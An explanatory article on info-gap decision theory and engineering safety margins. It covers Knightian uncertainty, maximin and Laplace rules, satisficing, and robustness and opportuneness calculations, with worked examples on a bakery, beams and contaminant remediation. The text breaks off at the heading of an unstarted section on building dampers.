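# Info-gap robustness analysis and the choice of safety margins when no probability model is trusted

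## Safety margins and the problem of missing probabilities

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when nobody trusts a probability distribution over the unknowns that matter. The analyst starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable outcome, then ranks the options by how wrong the estimate can be before the outcome falls below the minimum. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed the method, and people have used it in engineering design, conservation, economics and other fields. Critics object that it examines only values near the estimate, which may be badly wrong.

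The theory addresses the old practical question of how far short of a danger point to set a limit. The danger point might be a load on a beam, a dose of a chemical, or a level of an AI system's ability to help with an attack. If errors followed a known distribution, the designer could pick an acceptable chance of crossing the danger point and calculate the limit from that. But a limit is often needed when nobody can say how likely an error of a given size is.

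### Margins and factors

A safety margin is the distance a designer keeps between the expected state of a system and the state at which it becomes unacceptable. A safety factor expresses the margin as a ratio, such as capacity divided by expected load. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Ladders* standard requires a portable ladder to hold at least four times its maximum intended load (3.3 times for some extra-heavy-duty models). If the maximum intended load is 100 kg, the ladder must hold at least 400 kg, which gives a safety factor of 4 and a margin of 300 kg.

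The factor of four in that rule involves no probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the standard engineering explanation of what such factors are for. They compensate for five sources of failure: heavier loads than the designer foresaw, worse materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can in principle collect data on loads and materials and fit distributions to them. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or in what it is based on, and Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the chance that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety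 factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

The origin of the numbers is less clear. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858, and by the 1860s a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for tension. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a similar practice in toxicology. Toxicologists take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than mice, then by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others. Such rules draw on long practice as much as on theory, which is reasonable for ladders because so many have been used, but gives little support for a factor applied to a technology with no record.

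### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance of the model

Most later work relies on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances. A fire insurer with 100,000 similar houses faces risk in this sense. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

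Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook on decision theory divides decisions into three kinds, as *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". Real cases seldom fit the definition of risk. Hansson argues that only idealised dice, coins and roulette wheels clearly do, and that people who treat a practical decision as one of risk have chosen to simplify it.

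Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single decision is at stake, because people turn their opinion into odds and act on those odds as they would on any others. Someone who favours probabilities everywhere can therefore argue that if the designer is going to act on some odds anyway, it is better to write them down. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the usual reply, that strict Bayesians (who put a probability on everything uncertain) are "legitimately challenged to tell us where they get their numbers".

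Even a distribution fitted to data may be unreliable at the extremes, where failures happen, because most of the measurements come from the middle of the range. Hansson notes that test data on materials often cannot distinguish a gamma distribution from a lognormal one. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails. Ben-Haim (1994), in *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, bases much of the case for doing without probabilities on this weakness.

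Suppose an engineer designs a pressurised tube to have a one-in-a-million chance of bursting. The assumed distribution of pressures is right, except that one time in 100,000 a surge bursts the tube. The true chance of a burst is then about eleven in a million, and the engineer would need about 100,000 records to expect to see a single surge. Ben-Haim's paper gives a similar example with a tenfold increase, but that figure is mistaken. The error that the paper allows in the distribution raises the probability density at any pressure by at most 0.1 per cent, so it can raise the chance of a burst by no more than that. The argument therefore works only for errors that, like the surge, are tiny in absolute terms but large compared with the tail probability.

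Severe uncertainty, which policy analysts usually call deep uncertainty, is a situation in which nobody trusts any probability distribution over the relevant unknowns. It has degrees. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an influential scale by W. E. Walker and colleagues, which starts just below certainty:

- Statistical uncertainty is roughly what Knight called risk.
- Under scenario uncertainty, people can give a range of outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to attach probabilities.
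- Under recognised ignorance, they do not know how the quantities are related, and even the basis for writing scenarios is weak.
- Under total uncertainty, they do not know that they do not know.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a further step between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for evidence that supports a range of probabilities but no single figure.

Walker and colleagues also classify uncertainty by where it occurs in the analysis. An engineer may have the right equation for a bending beam but be unsure how stiff the steel is. This is parameter uncertainty, and better measurement reduces it. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, as when the engineer knows the stiffness precisely but may be using the wrong equation. It is more dangerous when setting a margin because more measurements of the stiffness will not reveal the error. For example, a designer who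 has never heard of metal fatigue can calculate a large margin against another kind of failure without checking whether the part will fail by fatigue.

### Two classical rules and what they cost

Decision theorists have two long-established rules for choosing without probabilities. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, illustrates both with a puzzle in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007). Someone finds four envelopes on the doorstep and may open only one, after which the others self-destruct. Each envelope lists the amounts it might contain, in Australian dollars, but nothing indicates which amounts are likelier.

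| Envelope | Possible amounts | Worst amount | Average amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10; 20; 300; 786 | 10 | 279 |
| E2 | 2; 10,234; 4,000,000 | 2 | 1,336,745 |
| E3 | 201; 202 | 201 | 201.50 |
| E4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Laplace's rule, the principle of insufficient reason, treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. If f(d, s) is the payoff of decision d in state s, and there are n possible states, the rule selects the decision with the largest average payoff, (1/n) Σ f(d, s). Here that is E2, whose average is far larger than any other decision's. The rule is attractive because it turns a problem without probabilities into an ordinary problem of risk, which can be solved with all the tools of statistics.

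The rule makes the chooser invent probabilities. Nobody said that E2 had a one-in-three chance of holding four million dollars. Worse, the invented figures depend on how the chooser describes the possibilities. Suppose an engineer knows only that a crack in a metal plate is between 0 and 2 mm long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the crack is shorter than 1 mm is one half. If the engineer instead treats all values of the squared length, which runs from 0 to 4, as equally likely, the chance is one quarter, even though the engineer knows nothing more about the crack. Sniedovich adds that the rule does not work when the unknown could be any real number, because no uniform distribution covers the whole number line.

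The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a harsher rule in the 1940s. Maximin tells the chooser to find the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best. In symbols, the rule picks the decision d that achieves

max over d of [ min over s of f(d, s) ].

Maximin selects E3, which pays at least 201 dollars. The chooser acts as though each option's worst outcome were certain, whereas Laplace's rule treats uncertainty as risk.

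That guarantee can be expensive. The person who opens E3 has given up a possible four million dollars to avoid ending up 199 dollars poorer. Sniedovich himself calls maximin extremely conservative and warns that it can lead to very costly overprotection. It also needs a boundary on what might happen. If nobody can put a ceiling on the load that a bridge may have to carry, every design collapses in its worst case, and the rule cannot tell a strong bridge from a weak one. An engineer can of course impose a ceiling, but then the choice of ceiling does much of the work. (Sniedovich and Ben-Haim disagree about whether info-gap theory is itself a form of maximin.)

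Laplace's rule and maximin also ignore the best estimate that engineers usually have, giving it no special standing among the possible values. An engineer may distrust every probability distribution for the load on a bridge and still have a best estimate of that load.

### Good enough instead of best

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon questioned a different assumption, that the chooser must look for the best option. He called the search for an option that is good enough "satisficing". The idea grew out of field work in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where Simon found the school board and the public works department constantly disagreeing over how to divide money between maintaining playgrounds and supervising play. According to textbook economics, the managers should have balanced the marginal return on each activity, but nobody had a way to measure those returns.

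In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) said that decision makers can either find the optimum for a simplified world or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. In one of Simon's own projects, on how a factory should schedule production when demand fluctuates, the researchers assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best schedule easy to compute. That schedule was optimal only if the factory's costs really were quadratic, so for a real factory it was satisfactory at most. Simon thought that neither approach was better in general.

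In the envelope puzzle, a satisficing chooser asks which envelopes can meet a given need. Someone who must pay 200 dollars in rent tonight can open E3 or E4 and be sure of having enough, whatever the probabilities are. Someone who needs 10,000 dollars for an operation has to open E2, the only envelope that could hold that much. Neither the average nor the worst case takes these needs into account. The requirement must have a sound basis, however, because setting it carelessly will lead to a bad choice.

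Clausen and Cantwell tentatively classify safety factor rules as a form of satisficing. Their example is the advice to drive at least three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would leave too little room for variation in people's reaction times, and three is safe enough that four is unnecessary. They also report a serious objection to satisficing as a standard of rationality, which is that it makes no sense to settle for an adequate option when you know that another is better, all things considered.

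This objection is strongest when the chooser can tell which option is better. Under severe uncertainty, the option that looks best on the best estimate may turn out worst if that estimate is slightly wrong. This is a reason to accept a worse predicted outcome in return for more tolerance of error. The resulting rule, robust satisficing, is to choose the option that meets an adequate requirement over the widest range of error or of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robustness and satisficing are separable, and someone could care about robustness and still want to optimise. The case for robustness therefore does not by itself establish that "good enough" is the right target.

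### The origins of info-gap theory

Ben-Haim came to robust satisficing through engineering. His résumé lists a master's degree in nuclear engineering and a doctorate in chemistry, with a thesis in nuclear physics, both from Berkeley, and a career at the Technion from 1978. His own history of the theory, Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, has four stages. The first was the problem of measuring how much of a radioactive or toxic substance is inside a block of other material when the detector's reading depends on the substance's unknown position (Technion's *Assay of Material*). Ben-Haim published on this in 1985. The second concerned thin cylindrical shells, which tiny dents of unknown shape and position can weaken sharply, as Technion's *Mechanical Systems* explains. Ben-Haim and Elishakoff (1990), in *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics*, treated such imperfections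 with convex models. A convex model is a set of possible shapes or loads that fit the limited information available, without probabilities. It is convex because any blend of two members is also a member. In 1996 Ben-Haim built a theory of reliability on these sets. Its central question, in the words of Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, is "how wrong can the models and data be" before a design stops meeting its requirements. Books in 2001 and 2006 extended that question from machines to decisions of any kind. They also added the counterpart question of whether a decision can take advantage of a favourable surprise, which Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* calls opportuneness.

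## How an info-gap analysis works

An info-gap analysis works out how much error each option can tolerate. It uses three inputs: a model of how each option performs, the worst outcome the decision maker will accept, and a description of how the best estimate might be wrong. "Info-gap" is short for "information gap", Ben-Haim's name for the difference between what a decision maker knows and what they need to know to make a reliable decision.

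An invented example illustrates the whole procedure. A bakery can afford either to open a second shop (option 1) or to buy a larger oven (option 2). Next year's profit depends on how fast local demand grows. The owner's best estimate is 1 per cent, but the town is changing, and the owner does not trust any probability distribution for the growth rate.

### The three inputs

The system model, written R(q, u), gives the reward from decision q when the uncertain quantity turns out to be u. For the bakery, u is the growth in demand in per cent, and the reward is profit in thousands of dollars:

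R(1, u) = 2 + 8u

R(2, u) = 5 + 3u

At the nominal estimate, ũ = 1, the shop earns 10 and the oven earns 8. The shop's earnings rise and fall more with growth than the oven's do. In real applications, q and u can each be long lists. In *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020), q may include design parameters, operating choices and the start time.

The critical requirement, Rc, is the lowest acceptable outcome. If the bakery has to repay 5,000 dollars on a loan next year, Rc is 5. For quantities that should be small, such as the stress in a beam or the pollution in a river, Rc is instead the highest acceptable value, and the inequalities in the definitions are reversed.

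The third input is the info-gap model, U(α, ũ), which is a family of sets. For each horizon of uncertainty α, one set contains every value that u could take if the error were no larger than α. The bakery's model is

U(α, ũ) = { u : |u − ũ| ≤ α }, for α ≥ 0.

At α = 0.5, the set runs from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The owner is uncertain at two levels, because they do not know whether the true growth rate lies in this set or, if it does, which value it takes.

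Two axioms are central to the definition of an info-gap model in Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*:

- Contraction: U(0, ũ) = {ũ}. If there is no error, the nominal estimate is the only possible value.
- Nesting: if α ≤ α′, then U(α, ũ) ⊆ U(α′, ũ). A larger horizon of uncertainty keeps every value that a smaller one allowed, and usually adds more.

Some of Ben-Haim's papers add further axioms. *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2000) requires that the sets keep their shape when the estimate moves (translation) and grow in proportion to α (linear expansion). *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) treats only nesting as basic and allows other patterns of expansion. This helps with sets of probability distributions, for example, which cannot keep growing in proportion to α because no probability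 can exceed 1.

Neither axiom limits α. The sets usually grow without bound, so the family has no worst case unless a physical or logical limit sets one (a mass cannot be negative). An info-gap model also contains no likelihoods, and Ben-Haim (2010) warns against reading it as a uniform distribution. If growth were uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being below 0.6 per cent, but an info-gap set with the same limits does not specify that chance.

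### Robustness and opportuneness

The robustness of an option is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which it still meets the requirement for every value in the set:

α̂(q, Rc) = max{ α ≥ 0 : min R(q, u) ≥ Rc over u in U(α, ũ) }

For a given α, the analyst finds the smallest reward that any u in the set would produce and checks whether it is at least Rc. An option's robustness is the largest α that passes this check. If an option misses the requirement even when the estimate is right, no α passes, and its robustness is zero by convention.

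Opportuneness is the corresponding measure for good surprises. It uses a second, more ambitious target, the windfall reward Rw, and is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which some value in the set would reach it:

β̂(q, Rw) = min{ α ≥ 0 : max R(q, u) ≥ Rw over u in U(α, ũ) }

If no α is large enough, the opportuneness is infinite. Unlike robustness, opportuneness is better when it is low, because a small favourable error would then be enough. The wording can be confusing, because Ben-Haim (2026), in *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*, speaks of maximising opportuneness, which here means making β̂ as small as possible.

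The calculation for the bakery takes four steps.

1. Fix α and find the worst value of u in the set. Both options do worse when growth is lower, so the worst value is 1 − α.
2. Put that value into the system model to get the reward that each option guarantees up to α. The shop guarantees 2 + 8(1 − α) = 10 − 8α, and the oven guarantees 5 + 3(1 − α) = 8 − 3α.
3. Set the guaranteed reward equal to Rc and solve for α. The robustness is (10 − Rc)/8 for the shop and (8 − Rc)/3 for the oven, or zero if the result is negative.
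4. For opportuneness, do the same with the best value of u, which is 1 + α. The highest possible rewards are 10 + 8α and 8 + 3α, and the analyst sets these equal to Rw.

| Target profit | Measure | Option 1 (shop) | Option 2 (oven) | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | Robustness | 0.25 | 0 | Shop |
| At least 6.8 | Robustness | 0.40 | 0.40 | Either |
| At least 5 | Robustness | 0.625 | 1.0 | Oven |
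| A hoped-for 12 | Opportuneness | 0.25 | 1.33 | Shop |

If the owner needs a profit of 8, the shop will earn it as long as demand grows by at least 0.75 per cent. The oven will earn it only if growth is no lower than the estimate. If the owner needs 5, the oven will earn it even if demand does not grow at all, while the shop needs growth of at least 0.375 per cent. The shop can earn 12 if demand grows by 1.25 per cent, but the oven would need growth of 2.33 per cent.

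With a requirement of 8, the shop is better on both measures. With a requirement of 5, the oven is better on robustness, but the shop is still better on opportuneness. No formula resolves such conflicts. Ben-Haim observes that most decision makers rank their options by robustness and use opportuneness only for fine-tuning. This is sensible for someone with a loan to repay, since missing the payment matters more than missing a windfall.

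An option may also have to meet several requirements at once, such as a beam that must be both strong enough and stiff enough. One of Ben-Haim's solutions is to calculate the robustness for each requirement separately and use the smallest, which belongs to the requirement most vulnerable to error, as the option's overall robustness.

The first step was trivial for the bakery, but for a complicated system it can be a hard optimisation problem. The third step often remains simple. When the guaranteed reward falls in a straight line as α grows, as it does here, robustness equals the predicted outcome minus the requirement, divided by the loss per unit of error. This is the safety margin measured in units of error. The shop's margin of 5 over a requirement of 5 is larger than the oven's margin of 3, but the shop loses 8 per unit of error and the oven only 3, so the shop is less robust.

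### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots an option's robustness against the requirement. The bakery's curves are straight lines that fall as the requirement rises. The shop's line reaches zero robustness at a required profit of 10, and the oven's at 8. The lines cross at a required profit of 6.8, where both options have a robustness of 0.4.

The first is that a higher requirement leaves less robustness. Any value of u that gives a profit of at least 8 also gives at least 5, so lowering the requirement can never reduce an option's robustness. Ben-Haim proves a stricter version, the "gambler's theorem", under which robustness must rise when the requirement falls, provided that the reward function is uniformly continuous and both robustness values are positive. The slope of the curve gives what Ben-Haim calls the cost of robustness. The bakery's owner must give up 0.8 of guaranteed profit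 to gain 0.1 of robustness with the shop, but only 0.3 with the oven.

The second result, which Ben-Haim calls zeroing, is that the predicted outcome has no robustness. The shop's predicted profit is 10. If the owner requires a profit of 10, the shop meets that requirement at α = 0, where the set contains only the estimate. At any larger α, the set includes slightly lower growth, and the profit could fall below 10. The same reasoning applies to the oven at 8.

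Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, calls this property universal, but the lemma in the 2005 handbook chapter applies only when the worst outcome gets strictly worse as α grows. Suppose the bakery's owner could instead rent out the spare premises for a fixed 7,000 dollars, with no risk of default. The predicted outcome is 7, and no error in the growth estimate can change it.

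An option that has zero robustness at its predicted performance may still be very robust when the requirement is lower. The handbook chapter calls choosing the option with the best predicted performance "just wishful thinking", unless the designer is convinced that the models hide no uncertainty. But the chapter's own first example is a beam clamped at one end and carrying an uncertain load. For a beam of given mass, the shape with the lowest predicted stress is also the most robust, whatever stress limit the designer sets. The designer can therefore keep that shape and only has to stop relying on the predicted stress as a limit. Ben-Haim also acknowledges that the shortfall from the predicted optimum may be slight.

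Third, preferences can reverse. An owner who trusts the estimate always chooses the shop, because its predicted profit is 10 and the oven's is 8. An owner who ranks by robustness chooses the shop for any requirement between 6.8 and 10 and the oven for any requirement below 6.8. The preference reverses because the shop has the better prediction but is also more sensitive to error. If it were less sensitive than the oven, its curve would lie above the oven's at every requirement up to its predicted profit, and both owners would choose the shop.

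Ben-Haim considers such reversals especially common when a new design competes with an established one. The new design is predicted to perform better, but engineers understand it less well, and Ben-Haim calls the choice between them an innovation dilemma. The 2016 paper illustrates it with a hole drilled in a plate under tension. The stress concentration factor measures how much the stress rises at the edge of the hole. An unpolished hole is predicted to be circular, with a factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that raise the stress sharply. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with a predicted factor of 2.9. The robustness curves cross at a factor of 3.3. The designer should therefore polish the hole if the plate can tolerate a factor of 4, despite the worse prediction, but if the limit is 3, the unpolished hole is more robust.

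### Functions, distributions and models as unknowns

The bakery has a single uncertain number, but the same definitions work when u is a list of numbers, a whole function or a probability distribution. Only the sets change. In Ben-Haim (2017), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, the general rule is to choose the smallest family of sets consistent with what the analyst knows. Common forms include:

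- Fractional error: |u − ũ| ≤ α|ũ|. The error is in proportion to the estimate, so α = 0.2 means an error of up to 20 per cent. The bakery's model is also of this kind, because its estimate happens to be 1.
- Envelope: |u(t) − ũ(t)| ≤ αψ(t) at every t. The known function ψ(t) describes where the errors can be larger. If a hidden load could be present only on the left half of a beam, ψ would be 1 on the left and 0 on the right.
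- Ellipsoid: (u − ũ)ᵀW(u − ũ) ≤ α². Here u is a list of quantities, and the matrix W describes how variable each one is relative to the others and whether they tend to move together.
- Energy bound: ∫[u(t) − ũ(t)]² dt ≤ α². The error may be very large for a short time but cannot stay large.

An example with two quantities shows how a fractional-error model differs from an ellipsoid. Suppose an investor owns one share in each of two companies and expects each share to be worth 100 dollars. In a fractional-error model, each price can be wrong by up to 10 per cent regardless of the other, so the pair could be worth as little as 180 dollars. In the simplest ellipsoid, a circle with a radius of 10 dollars, the two errors cannot both reach 10 dollars at once, so the lowest value is about 186 dollars. If the investor knows that the two prices usually fall together, the analyst can stretch the circle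 into a tilted ellipse that includes more of those joint falls.

*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies an energy-bound model to a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A chemical had soaked into soil above an aquifer that supplied a town, and the decision was what fraction to remove. The unknown was the rate at which the chemical would reach the aquifer over time, which depends on rain and snowmelt. An energy bound suited the problem because it allows for one extreme flood as well as a long series of smaller ones. The robustness, which has the same structure as the bakery's, is the gap between the legal limit and the predicted concentration, divided by a measure of how strongly errors in the inflow affect the concentration. The paper calculates this for each moment and takes the lowest value, because the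 water has to meet the limit at all times.

The uncertain quantity can also be a probability distribution, so an analyst can use info-gap methods with a distribution that is only partly trusted. In an example from Ben-Haim's handbook chapter, the best available distribution for the force on a spring is uniform between zero and some value F. The engineer knows that larger forces sometimes occur, but not how often. The set at horizon α contains every distribution that gives forces above F a total probability of at most α and spreads the rest evenly below F. Suppose the spring breaks at 99.5 per cent of F, and the engineer will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Under the nominal distribution, the chance of failure is 0.5 per cent, which is within the limit. Ben-Haim's formula gives a robustness of only about 0.005, so the design stops meeting the requirement once forces above F have a probability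 of more than about half a per cent.

The method's most ambitious use is on structural uncertainty, where the form of the model itself is unknown. The handbook chapter fits a straight line through the origin to five made-up measurements (1.4, 2.6, 5.6, 8.6 and 15.9). The best-fitting slope is 2.50, with a mean squared error of 4.82. The analyst suspects that the true relationship also contains a squared term of unknown size and will accept a mean squared error of up to 5.5. With a slope of 2.50, the fit stays acceptable if the missing term's coefficient is between -0.033 and 0.033. A slope of 2.65 fits slightly worse, with an error of 5.09, but the fit stays acceptable for a coefficient of up to 0.045.

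Here the second-best model is more robust than the best one, but robustness analysis is no substitute for trying the alternative model when the data allow it. If the analyst fits a linear and a squared term together to the same five measurements, the squared term gets a coefficient of about 0.61, the linear term almost vanishes, and the mean squared error drops to about 0.5. The data follow a curve, so both straight lines are the wrong kind of model. Switching from one line to the other slightly increases the tolerance for a missing squared term, but that term is more than ten times larger than either line can tolerate.

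### What the analyst has to judge

Once the three inputs are chosen, the rest of the analysis is calculation, so much of the result depends on how people choose the inputs and interpret the answer.

The requirement sometimes comes from outside. At Los Alamos it was a regulatory limit on the concentration, and for the bakery it might be a loan repayment. In other cases the decision maker chooses it. Ben-Haim describes Rc as a free parameter, which people often set by going back and forth between the requirement and the robustness curve. In an example from the 2000 paper, a manufacturer with uncertain costs chooses how much to produce, and the curve of the best achievable robustness is steep at low profits and nearly flat at high ones. In the paper's units, raising the required profit from 0.5 to 1 lowers the robustness only from 2 to 1.5, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the robustness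 to 6. The manufacturer may therefore reasonably decide to require more profit, or to accept much less.

The same freedom lets someone who already prefers one option rig the result. Without a loan to fix the requirement, the bakery's owner could set it at 7,000 dollars and find the shop more robust (0.375 against 0.333), or at 6,000 dollars and find the oven more robust (0.667 against 0.5). Anyone who has to justify such a decision to others should be able to give a reason for the requirement that does not depend on which option it favours.

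The owner must also judge what shape and scale the sets should have, which matters most when the options depend on different unknowns. Suppose the oven's profit depended on the price of flour instead of growth in demand. To compare the options, the owner would have to decide how large an error in the flour price is equivalent to an error of one percentage point in growth. If the owner decided that flour prices were twice as hard to predict as first assumed, the oven's guaranteed profit would change from 8 − 3α to 8 − 6α. With a requirement of 5, its robustness would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The shop, at 0.625, would then become the better choice only because the owner's opinion of flour forecasts had changed.

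A poorly chosen shape can even exclude the dangerous possibilities from an unbounded family of sets. Ben-Haim's notes on uncertainty include a fractional-error model for probability densities, in which the true density at each point may differ from the nominal one by up to a fraction α. Applied to the spring, this model would never include a force above F, because the nominal density there is zero and any fraction of zero is zero, however large α becomes. The engineer would get a respectable-looking robustness figure that left out the overloads the analysis was meant to address.

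The analyst must then decide how much robustness is enough, which Ben-Haim calls an important value judgment. The decision depends partly on values, since a hospital should demand more robustness than a bakery, but it also depends on facts. According to the handbook chapter, whether the spring's robustness is small or large depends on how wrong the nominal distribution could be. For the bakery, a robustness of 1.0 is reassuring if forecasts of local demand have rarely missed by more than half a percentage point, but worrying if they have often missed by two points.

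Info-gap analysis is meant for people who do not know how wrong their estimate could be. They can rank the options without that knowledge. The oven is more robust than the shop at a requirement of 5, whatever the true error. But to decide whether the oven is safe enough to buy at all, the owner needs some idea of the likely size of the error, even if only from a rough comparison with past forecasts. Both the ranking and the decision depend on measuring the error from the nominal estimate, which is the part of the method that critics have attacked most.

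## Robustness and the engineering safety factor

For a part that carries a single uncertain load, info-gap robustness is simply the safety factor minus one. Suppose a designer estimates the load at ũ and knows that the part fails above a capacity C. If the load may exceed the estimate by a fraction α, the largest possible load is (1 + α)ũ. The part survives as long as this is no greater than C, so

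α̂ = C/ũ − 1.

The safety factor is C/ũ. A factor of 1.5 therefore allows for a load 50 per cent above the estimate, and the ladder rule's factor of 4 allows for one 300 per cent above it.

This gives the designer no new information about the part, but it does make clear what the factor covers. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, quotes a textbook that would rather call it a "factor of ignorance". The equation puts a figure on that ignorance, but only for the load, because it assumes that the capacity is exactly right. Suppose instead that the load may be higher than expected and the capacity lower, each by the same fraction α. The part now survives only if (1 + α)ũ ≤ (1 − α)C. Writing s for the safety factor, this gives

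α̂ = (s − 1)/(s + 1).

A factor of 1.5 now tolerates an error of only 20 per cent in each quantity, and a factor of 4 tolerates 60 per cent. An engineer who uses one factor to cover heavy loads, weak materials and faulty theory can tolerate much less error in each than the factor suggests.

### An optimal beam with no margin

Ben-Haim's handbook chapter derives a safety factor for a cantilever, which is a beam fixed to a wall at one end. The designer knows the beam's length L and width w, and expects a load of φ̃ newtons on every metre. The designer can vary the thickness T(x) with the distance x from the wall, and wants to keep the highest bending stress low without using much material. At the nominal load, the stress is

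σ(x) = 3φ̃(L − x)² / (wT(x)²).

The best shape has the same stress everywhere, because if one section had more stress than another, the designer could move material to it from the section with less. Equal stress requires T(x) to be proportional to L − x, so the beam tapers in a straight line from the wall to nothing at the tip.

A beam 2 metres long and 10 centimetres wide has an expected load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a stress limit of 75 megapascals. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the lightest design that meets the limit is 4 centimetres thick at the wall, and the stress is exactly 75 megapascals along the whole beam. If the load is 1 per cent heavier than expected, the whole beam exceeds the limit, so the design has no robustness. Minimising the weight removed any material that would have provided spare capacity.

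If the load instead varies along the beam but stays within α newtons per metre of φ̃ at every point, the worst case is a load of φ̃ + α everywhere, which raises the stress in proportion. As a fraction of the nominal load, the robustness is therefore again the safety factor (the stress limit divided by the predicted stress) minus one.

To get some robustness, the designer can accept a higher stress limit, if the material allows it, or add material. Ben-Haim adds a layer of constant thickness γ along the whole beam. If T₀ is the original thickness at the wall, the layer needed to tolerate an overload of a fraction f is

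γ = T₀(√(1 + f) − 1).

The square root appears because stress falls with the square of the thickness. The example beam needs a layer of about 0.9 centimetres to tolerate a 50 per cent overload. The chapter suggests treating γ itself as a safety factor, and *Safety Factors and Info-Gap Robustness* (Ben-Haim, 2022) describes f = 0 as having no safety factor. The safety factor in the usual sense of a ratio is 1 + f.

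Adding an even layer of 0.9 centimetres makes the tapered beam more robust but takes 45 per cent more material, because the beam is only 2 centimetres thick on average. Thickening the taper in proportion, from 4 to 4.9 centimetres at the wall, gives the same robustness with half as much extra material.

| Tolerated overload | Safety factor | Extra material with an even layer | Extra material with a thicker taper |
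|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 45% | 22% |
| 100% | 2 | 83% | 41% |

A conventional designer who multiplied the expected load by 1.5 and then looked for the lightest beam would also arrive at the thicker taper. For this problem, info-gap analysis explains the customary method but does not improve on it.

### When one ratio is not enough

The two approaches part when errors can take different forms. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Robustness of a Beam with Uncertain Load*, compares several kinds of load error on a beam that rests on a support at each end. Suppose the expected load is heaviest in the middle and falls away towards the supports in the shape of half a sine wave, and that the beam can bear 1.5 times the bending this load produces. If the errors have the same shape as the load, the beam tolerates an error of 50 per cent of the peak load. If the errors can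 be just as large near the supports as in the middle, it tolerates only 41 per cent. (The lecture's formula for the second case assumes an evenly spread nominal load, which would make the figure 22 per cent.)

Errors that alternate along the beam, with too much load in one place and too little in the next, do less harm because they partly cancel out. In Ben-Haim's approximation, robustness grows with the square of the number of half-waves, so the beam can tolerate an error with three half-waves that is about nine times as large as one with a single half-wave. The beam's safety factor is 1.5 in every case, but the amount of error it tolerates depends on which kinds of error the engineer considers possible.

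Loads can also make each other worse. Elishakoff calculates safety factors for a metal tube 3 metres long and 10 centimetres across, under a compressive force of 100 kilonewtons and a bending moment of 2 kilonewton-metres. The metal yields at about 2.2 times the stress that these loads produce, which suggests that the tube could take an overload of 120 per cent. The real figure depends on which load grows:

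| What increases | Safety factor | Tolerated overload |
|---|---|---|
| Both loads together | 1.85 | 85% |
| Compression only | 2.52 | 152% |
| Bending moment only | 3.37 | 237% |

The simple stress ratio is misleading because compression makes a bent tube bend further, so the stress grows faster than the loads. An info-gap analysis that allows for errors in both loads would give 85 per cent, the largest α at which the tube tolerates every combination of errors up to that size.

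Finding the worst combination can be difficult in a structure with dozens of uncertain stiffnesses and loads. Kanno and Takewaki (2025), in *Optimization-Based Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis of Structures Using Non-Probabilistic Modeling*, warn that standard optimisation software may stop at a combination that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The engineer then underestimates the worst response and overestimates the structure's robustness. One remedy is to solve an easier problem whose answer is certain to be at least as bad as the true worst case. This is conservative, though it may make a good design look fragile.

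In a 2016 study that Technion's *Mechanical and Structural Engineering* summarises, the same two researchers modelled a simple structure that deforms permanently when pushed too far. They applied two impulses in a row to imitate an earthquake on a nearby fault. Greater strength did not necessarily make the structure more robust. Which of two structures was more robust could also change with the performance requirement, and a safety factor on strength alone would miss both effects.

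### A damper for a tall building

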